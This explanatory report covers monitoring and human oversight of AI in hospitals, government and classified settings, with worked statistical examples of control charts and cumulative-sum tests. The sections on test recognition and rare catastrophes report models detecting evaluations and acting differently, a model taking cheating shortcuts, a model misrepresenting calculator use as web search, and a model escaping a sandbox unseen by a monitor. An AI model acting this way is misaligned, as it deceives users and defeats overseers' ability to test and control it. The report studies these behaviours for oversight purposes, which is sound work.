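# Continuous Human Oversight and Monitoring of AI in High-Risk, Sensitive and Classified Settings

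## What monitoring and human oversight mean, and where they are needed

Monitoring an artificial intelligence (AI) system means repeatedly or continuously measuring the system, its inputs, its outputs and its use once it is in operation. Human oversight means having people assigned to watch the system and step in to reduce harm. Hospitals, public services, armed forces and intelligence agencies need both, because a system that passed its tests may later change, or may be used with patients or equipment, or against adversaries, that the tests did not include.

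Monitoring and human oversight are both older than present-day AI. Psychologists and engineers studied for decades how people supervise automatic equipment in cockpits, nuclear power stations and factories, and Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026) base their account of AI oversight on that research in *Keeping an Eye on AI*. Aerospace firms have audited how the separate parts of an aircraft work together since the 1960s, according to Davis, Martin and Moon (2026) in *A Chain Is Only as Strong as Its Weakest Link*. Such audits don't always prevent disasters. Two Boeing 737 MAX 8 aircraft crashed in 2018 and 2019, killing 346 people, and Davis and colleagues put much of the blame on control software that went into service without adequate review and on pilots' lack of training in countering its errors. Both practices also draw on software operations. By 2008 software firms were settling on "DevOps",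 a way of working in which automated checks run throughout a program's life, and "MLOps" later extended it to machine learning. Rao, Keller and colleagues (2026) recount this history for the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems*, and warn that the inherited tools cover only a small part of what more advanced AI requires.

### Testing, monitoring, oversight and audit

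Suppose a hospital buys an AI tool that flags head CT scans with possible bleeding in the brain. Before the tool goes live, someone runs it on scans that specialists have already read and counts the missed bleeds and false alarms. This is pre-deployment testing, which measures a system's performance and risks before real use. The score holds for those scans and that version of the tool. Most such tests take place in controlled conditions, as Rao and colleagues point out, and so leave out much of what happens on a working ward.

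Monitoring begins when the tool goes live, even if only in a trial on a single ward. Rao and colleagues define it as starting when a system enters "at least partial working operation", and they include any type of measurement. The hospital might chart how many scans the tool processes each week, what share it flags and how often the radiologists disagree with it.

Even the crudest of these counts can be useful. The Mayo Clinic, a US hospital group, monitors 17 radiology algorithms it built. *State of the AI* (Cook, Klug and colleagues, 2026) describes a week in which one of them, a tool for mapping nerve fibres in the brain, ran zero times. Someone had changed the text label on the scans, so the routing software no longer recognised them and stopped sending them to the algorithm. An accuracy test before launch could hardly have caught this, because the fault arose later and lay outside the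 model.

Monitoring can also work scan by scan. Fang, Johnston and colleagues (2025) write in *Automated Real-time Assessment of Intracranial Hemorrhage Detection AI* that radiology tools commonly go unmonitored after launch. They tested a remedy on 2,919 head CT studies by training five extra models to look for bleeding and comparing their answers with those of a commercial detector. At least one of the five disagreed with the detector in 454 of the 592 studies it got wrong, but also in 848 studies it got right. In the remaining 138 errors, all five made the same mistake as the detector. Disagreement is therefore a reason for a person to check the scan again.

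Gaube and colleagues define human oversight as a deliberate human activity in which one or more people monitor an AI system and intervene when professional judgment, set criteria or the law call for action. Because oversight must be deliberate, an organisation has to give people the duty and train them for it. A passing doctor who happens to notice a false flag helps the patient but is not providing oversight. The power to intervene is equally important, whether that means correcting one output or withdrawing the whole system. A quality officer who can read the dashboard but can neither change anything nor alert anyone who can is only monitoring. Software can also monitor, without any person present at the time.

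Oversight also happens at different speeds. In Gaube and colleagues' scheme, which uses the same brain-scan example, a radiologist overrules the tool for one patient in real time. Senior radiologists and safety staff review many cases for recurring errors or for drift, a change over time that can make a system less accurate. Compliance officers and regulators check whether the hospital and the vendor are meeting their legal and contractual obligations.

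An audit is harder to separate from monitoring. *Can AI be Auditable?* (2025) gives the usual definition of an audit as a systematic, independent and evidence-based evaluation, typically against standards fixed beforehand. Davis and colleagues take a fuller set of conditions from aerospace. The auditor must come from outside, the procedure must follow a standard and leave a trail, and the evidence must come from the level at which the fault would occur, so a fault in how parts work together requires a test of the whole system. In the hospital, a firm with no stake in the tool could check the vendor's claims, the routing of scans and the records of past errors against a published standard. The monitoring logs would be part of its evidence.

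The examiner's independence and the standard the examiner applies distinguish an audit from monitoring better than timing does, because an audit can also run continuously. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) notes that an audit's conclusions about an AI company can become misleading within days or weeks, as models, software and user behaviour change. It calls for auditors to combine periodic deep reviews with reviews after major changes and continuous automated monitoring. *Toward Third-Party Assurance of AI Systems* (2026) leans towards a distinction based on timing, associating audits with "episodic inspections" and preferring the word "assurance" for an ongoing process of improvement.

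Usage in the field is looser than this. Cook and colleagues call their collection of failure data at Mayo part of an "ongoing medical algorithm audit", but under the aerospace conditions it is monitoring, because the team is examining its own algorithms. Davis and colleagues observe that work called AI audit often lacks independent oversight. At CAISI's 2025 workshops on monitoring, one participant asked how monitoring differs from an audit. Rao and colleagues list the relationship between the two among the field's open questions.

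### High-risk, sensitive and classified settings

A setting is high-risk when errors in it can seriously harm life, health, rights or security. *Article 3* of the EU's AI Act defines risk as the probability of harm combined with its severity, so a rare error can still be a serious risk if it could kill someone. The Act's list of "serious incidents" covers deaths and serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, breaches of fundamental-rights law, and serious harm to property or the environment.

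The US government uses the term "high-impact" for a similar idea. *Memo 25-21* from the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), which sets rules for federal agencies, requires minimum risk practices for high-impact systems. A system is high-impact if its output "serves as a principal basis for decisions or actions" with significant effects on rights or safety, as quoted in the National Law Review, regardless of how advanced the model is. A simple scoring formula that decides who loses a disability benefit is therefore high-impact, while a far more powerful model that drafts canteen menus is not.

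A setting is sensitive because of the data it handles. Under EU law, "special categories" of personal data include information on health, religion and ethnic origin. The European Commission text adds "sensitive operational data", meaning police and prosecution data whose disclosure could jeopardise criminal proceedings. Sensitive data complicate monitoring, because a log of everything patients type into a chatbot is a second store of confidential medical information. Participants at the CAISI workshops asked how to review system logs while preserving privacy, and Rao and colleagues list the threat to security and privacy among the barriers to monitoring.

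Classification restricts who may see the information. Executive Order 13526, issued by the White House in 2009, set three levels according to the damage that unauthorised disclosure could cause to national security: "exceptionally grave" damage for Top Secret, "serious" damage for Secret, and lesser damage for Confidential. According to The IT Law Wiki's summary of the order, a person seeking access generally has to show eligibility to the head of the agency, sign a nondisclosure agreement and have a need to know. Some classified networks are also air-gapped, meaning separated from the internet and from less secure networks. The CAISI workshops also raised, but did not settle, the question of how to monitor AI on air-gapped networks.

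A system can easily have one of these properties without the others. A payroll tool on a secret network is classified but low-risk, because its typical error is a wrong payment that the office can correct the following month. The brain-scan tool in a public hospital is high-risk because a missed bleed can kill a patient, yet no one on the ward needs a security clearance. That tool also handles sensitive data, but a system that controls the pressure in a city's water mains may be high-risk without holding any personal records. A program that sorts old psychiatric files by date for an archive is sensitive, though its mistakes are mostly a nuisance.

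The need for oversight depends on how much damage a tool's mistakes could do, so a "Secret" marking, which reflects the damage from a leak, is a poor guide to it. The EU's rule on oversight, artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 14*, similarly ties the measures for high-risk systems to their risks, level of autonomy and context of use. Classification does, however, limit who can monitor a system. A military system that helps to select targets can be both high-risk and classified, so it needs close scrutiny but few people have permission to provide it.

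### The parties

Seven parties recur in discussions of who watches an AI system and who acts on what they find.

| Party | What it does | In the brain-scan example |
|---|---|---|
| Developer | Builds the model or system | The company that trained the detector |
| Integrator | Builds a model into a larger working system | The firm that connects the detector to the hospital's image archive |
| Deployer | Uses the system in its own work | The hospital |
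| Operator | Does the task with the AI system | The radiologist reading the scan |
| Overseer | Has the duty to watch and intervene | A senior radiologist or clinical safety officer |
| Outside evaluator | Tests or audits the system independently | A university laboratory or audit firm |
| Regulator | Enforces the legal rules | The medical-device authority |

One person or organisation can fill several of these roles. The Mayo Clinic, for example, both develops and deploys its 17 algorithms. Gaube and colleagues point out that a radiologist who uses the tool, overrides a wrong output and reports the pattern to others is both an operator and an overseer.

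EU law calls the organisation that puts a system on the market the "provider", and an integrator may be a "downstream provider". "Operator" is the term most easily misread. In the European Commission text it covers providers, product manufacturers, deployers, importers and distributors, so it refers mostly to businesses and public bodies and hardly ever to the person at the screen.

Integrators may answer for a system whose most important component they do not control. Davis and colleagues cite Belo, an Argentine financial technology company that lost access to Anthropic's Claude model without warning. The loss disrupted more than 60 accounts, and the company's only recourse was an online form. Evaluators also depend on the model's developer. Brundage and colleagues argue that an audit of a company building on someone else's model is fully credible only if the underlying model or system has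 also been audited. They also hold that outside evaluators need secure access to non-public information, because public products and documents reveal too little.

Naming the parties leaves open which of them should do the monitoring. "Who should do monitoring?" was a question at the CAISI workshops, which developers, deployers and outside evaluators attended.

### What there is to watch

Monitoring also depends on the kind of AI. A static classifier, such as the brain-scan detector, gives one of a few possible answers and stays the same until someone replaces it. The hospital can count the detector's flags, check whether incoming scans still resemble the ones in the original test, and compare the detector's answers with the eventual diagnoses. The main difficulty is getting confirmed diagnoses, which often arrive late, cost a lot to collect or never come.

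A language model writes text rather than choosing from such a short list of answers. If it drafts the radiology report, it may describe the bleed correctly but invent an operation the patient never had, and a count of right and wrong flags would miss this. It can also produce different text for the same request. Rao and colleagues report that evaluators often lack a reliable reference for deciding whether an output is correct, and that users need monitoring too, because people change their behaviour as they get used to a system. Detecting sycophancy, a model's habit of agreeing with whatever the user already believes, requires reading both the user's messages and the model's replies.

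An agent is an AI system, usually built on a language model, that carries out a task over many steps by using other software. In a hospital, an agent might order a follow-up scan, update the patient's record and message the surgeon on call. The overseer has to know what the agent did, in what order and with whose permission, as well as what it wrote. The records of those actions may be scattered across several computer systems, and when many agents are working, communication delays can make it impossible to capture what they are all doing at one moment. Rao and colleagues add that some AI models, whether or not they are agents, can detect when they are being evaluated and may behave differently at other times. For systems made up of several interacting agents, Gaube and colleagues concede that real-time human oversight may be infeasible, and that such systems might also need built-in limits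 on their behaviour before deployment.

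## Why testing before use is not enough

The argument for monitoring has four premises:

1. A test result holds for the versions, inputs and uses that the testers tried.
2. Versions, inputs and uses change in service.
3. The change can do serious harm before anyone notices it by chance.
4. Monitoring can reveal the change in time to act.

If all four premises hold for a system, an organisation that relies only on the test score runs a risk that monitoring would reduce. There is good evidence that conditions change once a system is in use. The evidence that monitoring catches problems in time is patchier, and recent results for the most capable models are discouraging.

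### What a test result covers

Testing covers only a sample of the cases a system will be used on. A hospital that tests its bleed detector on 1,000 scans has to infer how it will handle all the others, and that inference fails wherever the sample has a gap. The National Academies' *AI Technical Risks Under Operational Conditions* (2023), written for the US Air Force, gives the example of a model that will be inaccurate in the cold because it has no training data from below-freezing weather. The model can't be relied on to flag the problem either, because AI models are poor at detecting inputs unlike their training data.

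In a backdoor attack, an adversary poisons the training data so that a chosen trigger, such as a pattern painted on a vehicle's roof, makes the model fail. The model can still do well on every test that lacks the trigger. Testers cannot try every possible trigger, so the National Academies recommend monitors that check the system while it runs.

Even a sample without gaps supports only a limited conclusion. Suppose the detector reads all 1,000 scans correctly, and the scans are independent random draws from those the hospital will see in use. If the true failure rate is *p*, the chance of a clean run is (1 − *p*)^1000. The highest failure rate still compatible with the result at 95% confidence is the one that would produce a clean run only 5% of the time:

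(1 − *p*)^1000 = 0.05, which gives *p* ≈ 3/1000 = 0.3%

Under this shortcut, which statisticians call the rule of three, the upper limit on the failure rate after *n* tests without a failure is about 3/*n*. After 1,000 such tests, the limit is 0.3%, or 30 failures a day at 10,000 uses a day. The true rate may be far lower, or even zero, but the tests can't rule out 30 failures a day. The hospital would need about 30,000 tests without a failure to rule out more than one failure a day at that volume, and about 11 million to rule out more than one a year.

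Generative models are harder to test because their answers to the same input can differ, subtly or even vastly, as Rao and colleagues note. If a chatbot gets a question about a drug dose wrong one time in 20, a tester who asks it once has a 95% chance of seeing a correct answer, and a tester who asks it ten times still has a 60% chance of seeing ten correct answers. Over thousands of different questions this variation averages out, and the rule of three still gives an upper limit on the overall failure rate. But a single correct answer is weak evidence that the chatbot is reliable on one particular question where a wrong answer could kill a patient. The tester also can't count 100 questions asked ten times each as 1,000 independent tests.

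### Models that recognise a test

A test score is also a poor guide if the system behaves differently under test. A scan detector cannot distinguish a test scan from a patient's, but language models can often distinguish tests from real use. In *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) asked 12 models whether each of 746 transcripts came from a test or from real use. They scored the answers by AUROC, roughly the probability that a model rates a random test transcript as more test-like than a random real one. The models scored between 0.76 and 0.89, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, and the newest closed model in each family did best.

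On 2 December 2026, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models before release, published *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), which warns that several properties that make it possible to monitor AI systems are weakening. In 96% of runs of one pre-deployment test, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was being evaluated, according to *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), an account of the findings on the Chinese news site 凤凰网. Google's Gemini 4 Argon wrote in its reasoning that evaluators were reading it.

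The 96% figure counts how often the possibility came up, whether or not it changed what the model did. A model that raised the same question during ordinary work could produce a similar figure.

Evidence on behaviour is mixed. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) describes a quick and admittedly tentative experiment that gave Claude Fable 5.2 a task designed to tempt it into cheating. The model took a shortcut in 34% of runs, but in only 7% when the prompt began with a line stating that the environment was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour. The same line barely affected the previous version, Fable 5.1, whose rate fell from 57% to 53%.

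OpenAI researchers Hsu and Arnesen (2026) found a gap in the opposite direction in *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*. All six models they studied did worse in safety tests than when making comparable decisions in real use. Telling a model that it was being tested made no significant difference to its score, but telling it what the test was for did. Correct and incorrect descriptions of the purpose moved the score in opposite directions. These results may be compatible with peralice's, since the line about agent behaviour also hinted at what the benchmark measured.

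Anthropic used tools that read a model's internal activity to look for cases where awareness of a test shaped a substantive choice. It found them in 43% of Mythos 5.2's audit transcripts, up from 36% for Claude Opus 5.5, according to *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026). The post reasonably criticizes Anthropic for giving little or no estimate of whether those choices made the model look safer or less safe, or by how much.

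If a model recognises a test, its score may be too high or too low, and evaluators can't correct it with a standard adjustment. In at least one case, an outside evaluator declined to issue an alignment assessment, a judgment of whether a model behaves as its developer intends, because the model appeared to recognise the test. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) recounts the episode and calls test recognition "the blind spot of any behavioral instrument". *Evaluation Awareness*, from the think tank Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), argues that test recognition is one reason to strengthen safeguards after deployment.

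### What changes in service

Drift can affect how often each kind of input arrives or how likely each answer is to be right for a given input. If X is the input and Y is the right answer, these are written P(X) and P(Y|X).

A shift in P(X) means that the mix of inputs has changed. For example, a hospital might buy a new scanner that produces grainier images, or begin to treat more children. What counts as a bleed stays the same, but the detector now receives scans that were rare or absent in its test. The National Academies list similar military cases, including dirt building up on a sensor and landscapes slowly changing in satellite images. An update to a sensor's software can have the same effect, even though nobody has changed the AI model.

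A shift in P(Y|X) means that the same input now has a different correct answer. For example, a model might classify trucks in aerial photographs as civilian or military. If an armed group starts moving weapons in trucks that used to carry food, the correct answer changes even though the photographs can look the same. Charts of the incoming images would show nothing unusual, and analysts would discover the problem only by learning what some of the trucks were carrying. Similarly, a model that predicts a clinic's waiting times from the number of patients in the queue becomes inaccurate when the clinic hires a second doctor.

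The system can also change, since the developer may update or retrain the model or connect it to new tools. OpenAI measures 20 kinds of misbehaviour in ChatGPT, from sexual content to deceiving users about the use of tools. Between GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4, 11 of the 20 became more or less common by a factor of at least 1.5, according to figures from Williams, Sheahan and colleagues in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*. After an earlier update, GPT-5.1, the model began using its web browser as a calculator and presenting this to the user as a search, which the company named "calculator hacking". Changes in the software around a model can also affect whether it works. At the Mayo Clinic, a new text label on the scans stopped an unchanged algorithm from running.

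Finally, users change their behaviour. Doctors who have come to trust the detector may start sending it kinds of scans that its developer never tested. If radiologists begin to skim the scans it has not flagged, the hospital will miss more bleeds even though the inputs and the detector's accuracy have not changed. Testing the model alone could not have predicted this, and tracking its accuracy would not reveal it.

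### How models age

*Temporal quality degradation in AI models* (Vela, Sharp and colleagues, 2022) is the broadest measurement of how models deteriorate over time, though it predates the wide use of language models. The study applied four standard kinds of model, from a simple linear regression to a neural network, to each of 32 datasets, making 128 pairs. Two datasets covered the weather in Basel, four covered patient delays at outpatient clinics, 15 covered flight delays at US airports and 11 covered share prices. The study excluded data with abrupt changes in the quantity to be predicted.

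They then simulated 20,000 deployments. In each, they trained a model on a year of data up to a random date, left it unchanged, and tested it on data from a later date. They measured deterioration as the model's error at the later date divided by its error when new. All the models began with reasonable accuracy, and 91% of the pairs deteriorated.

Some models deteriorated gradually, while others performed well for a long period and then failed abruptly. On one dataset, the neural network was accurate for a year before it began to fail, while the linear model stayed accurate throughout. For other models, the typical error hardly changed but the spread of errors widened, so individual predictions became less reliable in a way that an average would not have revealed.

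Vela and colleagues' comparison of a neural network with a linear model supports the conclusion that the same drift can ruin one model's accuracy and leave another's intact. They go too far in also concluding that ageing is a separate phenomenon, which data drift can trigger but not fully explain. A frozen model's average error depends only on P(X) and P(Y|X), so it can't change if both stay the same. Screening out abrupt changes in the data can miss slow or hidden ones, so a hospital can't infer from steady-looking data that its model is still accurate.

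The 91% figure includes mild as well as severe deterioration, and 44 of the 128 pairs involved share prices, which are unstable. Yet even if all 44 deteriorated, so did at least 72 of the other 84, or about 86%. A bigger limitation is that the models were small and predicted a number. A bleed looks much the same from one year to the next, so a model that detects bleeds on scans probably ages more slowly than one that forecasts flight delays. The study shows that ageing is common, but not how long any particular system will stay accurate.

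### Harm before anyone notices

The people who use a system every day may not notice when it goes wrong. Suppose 500 clinicians share the 10,000 daily uses in the earlier example, and the system fails 30 times a day. Each clinician makes 20 requests a day and meets a failure about once in 17 days on average. In that time, the organisation has about 500 failures. Because nobody is adding up the cases, the clinician may well take the failure for a one-off.

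A clinician may not recognise a failure, because many failures give no sign. When a model misses a bleed, its result looks the same as it would for a normal scan until the patient gets worse. Calculator hacking looked to the user like a web search. Hospitals across the United States relied on one sepsis warning model for years before outside researchers published how many cases it missed.

AI in high-risk settings needs monitoring during use, as well as testing beforehand, because the first sign of a problem may be someone's death. In a low-risk setting, complaints will reveal the problem soon enough, and waiting for them does little harm.

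### Whether monitoring finds the change in time

Monitoring has to find the fault, and someone has to act on it, before the damage becomes serious. Checking even a small share of outputs can find a fault within days. If reviewers check a random 1% of outputs and recognise every failure they see, they will catch the first one after about 100 failures on average. At 30 failures a day, that takes a little over three days. If they check 10%, it takes about ten failures, or eight hours. In general, if monitoring catches a share *q* of failures, an average of 1/*q* will occur up to and including the first one caught.

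Reviewers miss some failures, and automated checks such as the one Fang and colleagues tried also have gaps. Measurement after release can still correct a badly mistaken forecast. Before releasing GPT-5.4, OpenAI's researchers could have expected calculator hacking in 1.7 of every 100,000 replies, based on an estimate from Williams and colleagues' method. When they ran the same measurement on real traffic after release, they found a rate of 35.2 per 100,000, about 21 times the estimate.

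AISI's *Technical primer* (2026) similarly states that monitoring can prevent harm by triggering automatic safeguards or human review, but that many of the techniques are new and their limits are "poorly understood". The premise therefore holds for only some faults. It is safest to rely on for faults that recur, leave a trace and do their damage gradually.

### Freezing the system

Someone could accept everything said about tests but reject the premise that versions, inputs and uses change in service. They could argue that the system doesn't have to change, because the hospital could test one version thoroughly, lock it and refuse all updates.

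A locked model can't acquire new misbehaviour from an update, the way GPT-5.1 did. Locking also avoids a less obvious risk, that retraining will change how a model treats different groups. When Vela and colleagues retrained a model of patient waiting times, the effect of a patient's age or gender on its prediction could be positive, negative or absent, depending on the retraining date. A model that passed a fairness check might therefore fail it after retraining.

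But the hospital can't stop its patients, its staff or an adversary from changing. The models in the ageing study were frozen after training, and nine in ten pairs still deteriorated. A frozen system also keeps its known faults and soon falls behind newer ones. Freezing fits badly with the Pentagon's aim of deploying new models within 30 days of their public release. The better reason to freeze a system between planned updates is that it makes monitoring results easier to interpret. If the error rate rises while the model stays the same, the cause must lie outside the model.

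### Testing more

Another objection is that the problem comes from small, artificial tests, and that larger, more realistic ones would solve most of it. This is an objection to the premise that a test result applies only to what the testers tried, since the larger tests would cover nearly everything.

The best evidence for testing before use comes from a method that Williams and colleagues studied, which OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) describes for a wider audience. The developer takes recent real conversations, removes identifying details and replaces the old model's last reply with one from the new model. Another AI model then grades the new replies for misbehaviour. The researchers analysed about 1.3 million conversations from four releases.

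The simulation's estimates of how often each misbehaviour would occur were typically off by a factor of 1.5. Among the 13 misbehaviours whose frequency changed substantially, it predicted the direction of change for 12, compared with 7 for a standard set of difficult prompts. It would also have revealed calculator hacking before release. The simulation largely removes the problem of test recognition. GPT-5.2 labelled 5.1% of simulated conversations and 5.4% of real ones as tests, compared with nearly 100% of traditional tests.

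The method can't be expected to measure misbehaviour rarer than about one in 200,000 messages. For GPT-5.4, its predictions were on average no more accurate than assuming that every rate would stay the same as with the previous model. Its largest error was the 21-fold miss on calculator hacking, although Williams and colleagues trace most of that to differences between the simulated and real environments, which better engineering might fix. Users may also treat a more capable model differently, in ways that can't be predicted from old conversations.

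The main study left out business accounts, traffic from other companies' software and conversations with attached files, and use by a hospital or government agency is likely to fall into one of those groups. Outside evaluators can use public conversations instead, but with 100,000 of these the average error rose from a factor of 1.75 to 2.44. This method of testing also depends on monitoring, because it needs records of real use collected while an earlier model was in service.

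More testing therefore largely works for catching common failures present at release. It does much less to catch problems caused by later changes, and for rare failures the number of tests needed soon becomes impractical. Each of the 11 million clean tests in the earlier calculation would need a scan and a trustworthy diagnosis to check the result against.

### Rare catastrophes

The most serious objection is that monitoring may not reveal a change in time. Some failures are so rare and so destructive that the first one is already a disaster. A fault that occurs once in ten million uses would take, on average, about 27 years to appear at 1,000 uses a day, and until then the charts might show nothing wrong. Even a monitor that catches every failure (*q* = 1) can't prevent the first one if it reports failures only after they happen.

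This objection mostly succeeds against monitoring that only records and reports, so the reply has to rely on monitors that stop an action before it takes effect. The National Academies sensibly suggest checking these monitors by deliberately making the system fail, with a simulated backdoor attack, to see whether the monitor detects it. Testers can use this method to simulate catastrophic failures that have never happened, but only those that someone has thought of.

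For advanced AI agents, though, such monitors may be becoming less effective. Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) write in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, the technical report behind AISI's findings, that some properties that monitoring depends on are weakening faster than they expected. In one experiment, researchers had models try to escape from a simulated sandbox, an isolated environment that limits what a program can reach, while a monitor checked their actions but not their reasoning. Claude Mythos 5.2 escaped the weakest sandbox without raising an alarm in 45% of the attempts it carried out, compared with less than 15% for earlier models, 凤凰网 reports.

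The test conditions favoured escape because the researchers used a pre-release version of the model with its safeguards switched off. The model refused to try in 64% of runs, so undetected escapes occurred in about 16% of all runs. The monitor caught nearly all the attempts that needed the most complicated actions. AISI still considers monitoring useful, especially where misbehaviour is hard to hide or takes long reasoning, but sees no sign that the trend will reverse by itself.

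Developers respond by combining methods. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* (2026) describes fixed tests, monitoring during training and use, and adversarial audits in which people try to provoke bad behaviour, and explains where each falls short. Trying to provoke failures is especially important for rare catastrophes, because testers don't have to wait for one to occur naturally. If a single failure would be intolerable, and neither these audits nor a monitor that can block the system's actions makes it unlikely enough, the remaining options are to restrict what the system can do or not to use it for that purpose.

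## How monitoring detects a problem and what follows

Monitoring works as a loop. The deployer logs what the system does, uses the log to measure its performance, and compares the result with a baseline, the level that counts as normal. When the measurement crosses an alert threshold, someone investigates. If there is a fault, someone intervenes and then checks that the repair worked.

The Mayo Clinic went through most of this loop with a tool that outlines the arteries of the neck and brain on CT scans. Cook and colleagues report that the monthly share of scans on which the tool produced no output kept rising through much of 2024, while the running average stayed below 5%. Specialists reported the failures one at a time, and each looked like a separate problem. Nobody looked at the logged failures together until the annual review, when the team compared them with successful scans and found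 that new scanners were producing images too large, and slices too thin, for the tool to process. The team stopped sending the tool images larger than 512 × 512 pixels or slices thinner than 0.5 mm, and began developing a new model.

### What to measure, and what gets in the way

In March 2026 the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), CAISI's parent body, published Rao and colleagues' survey of monitoring as NIST AI 800-4. The survey sorts monitoring into six categories, each with a guiding question. The right-hand column gives examples for the hospital's bleed detector.

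| Category | Question | Possible measurement |
|---|---|---|
| Functionality | Does the system continue to work as intended? | Share of bleeds it misses |
| Operational | Does it maintain consistent service across its infrastructure? | Minutes from scan to result |
| Human factors | Is it transparent to people and high in quality? | How often radiologists overrule it, and why |
| Security | Is it secure against attacks and misuse? | Attempts to tamper with scans |
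| Compliance | Does it follow the relevant rules? | Uses outside the approved purpose |
| Large-scale impacts | Does it promote human flourishing? | Differences in outcome between groups of patients |

CAISI staff drafted the categories from 23 papers, with suggestions from three language models. The staff held three online workshops in April and May 2025, attended by 33 federal experts, 26 outside experts and 157 participants from NIST's AI Consortium. Two reviewers then sorted the participants' remarks by theme, and the literature review grew to 87 papers. Human factors took up a larger share of the workshop remarks than of the literature, and security took up a smaller share. NIST AI 800-4 is therefore a good guide to what practitioners find difficult, but its method can't establish which monitoring techniques work. The literature review also stops at June 2025.

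Five kinds of obstacle cut across the categories:

- Practitioners lack trusted guidelines for methods and tools.
- They can't see enough of how models work, and organisations share little information about incidents.
- Models and the software around them change faster than monitoring plans do.
- Competition rewards quick releases and discourages disclosure.
- Monitoring takes money, computing power and qualified staff.

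Participants wanted agreed baselines and "deviation thresholds" that would trigger a review. One said it was unclear what the plan was once someone detected an anomaly. A deployer that buys anomaly-detection software still has to choose its own thresholds and decide who will respond.

### Checking a random sample

The most direct way to measure accuracy is to have people check a random sample of outputs. If reviewers check *n* cases and find *x* errors, their estimate of the error rate is *x*/*n*. The estimate varies from sample to sample, with a standard deviation of √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*), where *p* is the true error rate.

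Reviewers who look only at complaints and cases flagged by software will miss errors that nobody reported and the software didn't flag. *When evaluation becomes intervention in clinical AI* (Abou Mrad, Conti and colleagues, 2026) therefore recommends reviewing a random sample of unflagged cases and analysing any extra sample of high-risk cases separately. It also recommends that reviewers not be told the verdict they are checking, because it could influence their own.

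The sample also has to change when the patient population does. Suppose a tool makes errors on 5% of adults and 20% of children, and the hospital always checks nine adults for every child. The hospital will measure an error rate of 6.5%. If children later make up half the patients, the true rate will rise to 12.5%, but the hospital will still measure 6.5%. Kore, Abbasi Bavil and colleagues (2024), in *Empirical data drift detection experiments on real-world medical imaging data*, warn of this problem and suggest using drift detection so that reviewers know when to change the sample.

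### A worked example

A control chart plots a measurement over time and marks limits around the baseline, usually three standard deviations away. Suppose the bleed detector has a baseline error rate of 4%, and radiologists check 200 random scans each week. The standard deviation of the weekly result is

√(0.04 × 0.96 / 200) ≈ 1.39 percentage points,

so the upper limit is 4% + 3 × 1.39%, or about 8.2%. In whole cases, 17 errors in a week trigger an alert and 16 do not.

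Suppose the true error rate rises to 6%. The radiologists will find an average of 12 errors a week, fewer than the 17 needed to trigger an alert. The chance of an alert in any given week is about 9.5%, so the hospital waits an average of 10.6 weeks for one. If the error rate had risen to 12% instead, the chance of an alert in the first week would have been about 95%. The chart therefore detects a large increase quickly but a moderate one slowly, and the moderate increase may do more harm in total because it lasts longer.

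The harm done in the meantime is

extra errors = uses per day × added error rate × days to detect and respond.

If the hospital uses the detector 1,000 times a day, an added error rate of two percentage points means 20 extra errors a day. Detecting the problem takes 74 days on average, and finding and fixing the cause takes another week, so the detector makes about 1,600 extra errors over the 81 days.

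A cumulative-sum test, or CUSUM, adds up small excesses from week to week instead of judging each week separately. The running total after week *i* is

*S*ᵢ = max(0, *S*ᵢ₋₁ + *x*ᵢ − *μ*₀ − *k*),

where *x*ᵢ is the number of errors that week, *μ*₀ is the baseline number and *k* is an allowance that keeps ordinary fluctuations from piling up. The test triggers an alert when *S* exceeds a threshold *h*. In the example *μ*₀ is 8. A common choice for *k* is half a standard deviation, here about 1.4 errors, and for *h* five standard deviations, here about 14.

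If the radiologists find 12, 11, 14, 13, 10 and 13 errors in successive weeks, the running total rises to 2.6, 4.2, 8.8, 12.4, 13.0 and 16.6. The alert comes in the sixth week, although no week came close to 17 errors. At a 6% error rate, the alert takes about six weeks on average.

The table compares four designs for a case in which the error rate rises from 4% to 6% and the repair takes a week. The figures for the cumulative test are approximate.

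| Design | Alert when | Average wait | Extra errors | False alarms at 4% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 200 cases, limit at 3 standard deviations | 17 errors in a week | 10.6 weeks | 1,600 | One in 6 years |
| 200 cases, limit at 2 standard deviations | 14 errors in a week | 3.2 weeks | 580 | One in 7 months |
| 200 cases, cumulative test | Running total above 14 | 6 weeks | 980 | One in 10 years |
| 800 cases, limit at 3 standard deviations | 49 errors in a week | 2.2 weeks | 440 | One in 7 years |

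The cumulative test prevents about 600 errors without requiring anyone to check another scan. Checking 800 cases prevents even more, but at five minutes a case it would take radiologists 67 hours a week instead of 17. A hospital with a single detector should probably choose the lower limit, since preventing 1,000 errors is worth investigating one false alarm every seven months. With 50 such charts, though, it would have about three false alarms every two weeks, and people who get many false alarms begin to ignore real ones.

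A cumulative test detects small shifts sooner than a control chart does, but it can be slightly slower to detect large ones. The textbook chapter *Time Weighted Control Charts in Phase II* compares the two methods on standard data. When the mean shifts by one standard deviation, a control chart takes 44 measurements on average to detect the change, and a cumulative test takes 10. For a shift of three standard deviations, the control chart takes 2.0 measurements and the cumulative test takes 2.6. Many monitoring teams therefore run both on the same data.

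Raising the threshold of a cumulative test can remove most false alarms while detecting almost as many real changes, though it detects them later. *KAISEN* (2026) describes 48 simulated runs with models that predict patients' risk of disease. When the threshold rose from four to eight standard deviations, false alarms fell from 59 to 11. The test detected the change in 38 of the 48 runs instead of 41, and its average delay roughly doubled, from about 1.5 to 2.9 measurement periods. Even at the most sensitive setting, it missed the change in seven runs.

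### When correct answers come late

The worked example assumes that radiologists can tell at once whether the detector was right. If they have to wait four weeks for a confirmed diagnosis, another 560 errors accumulate at 20 a day. Some outcomes take far longer to confirm, and the hospital never learns of others because the patient recovers at home or moves away.

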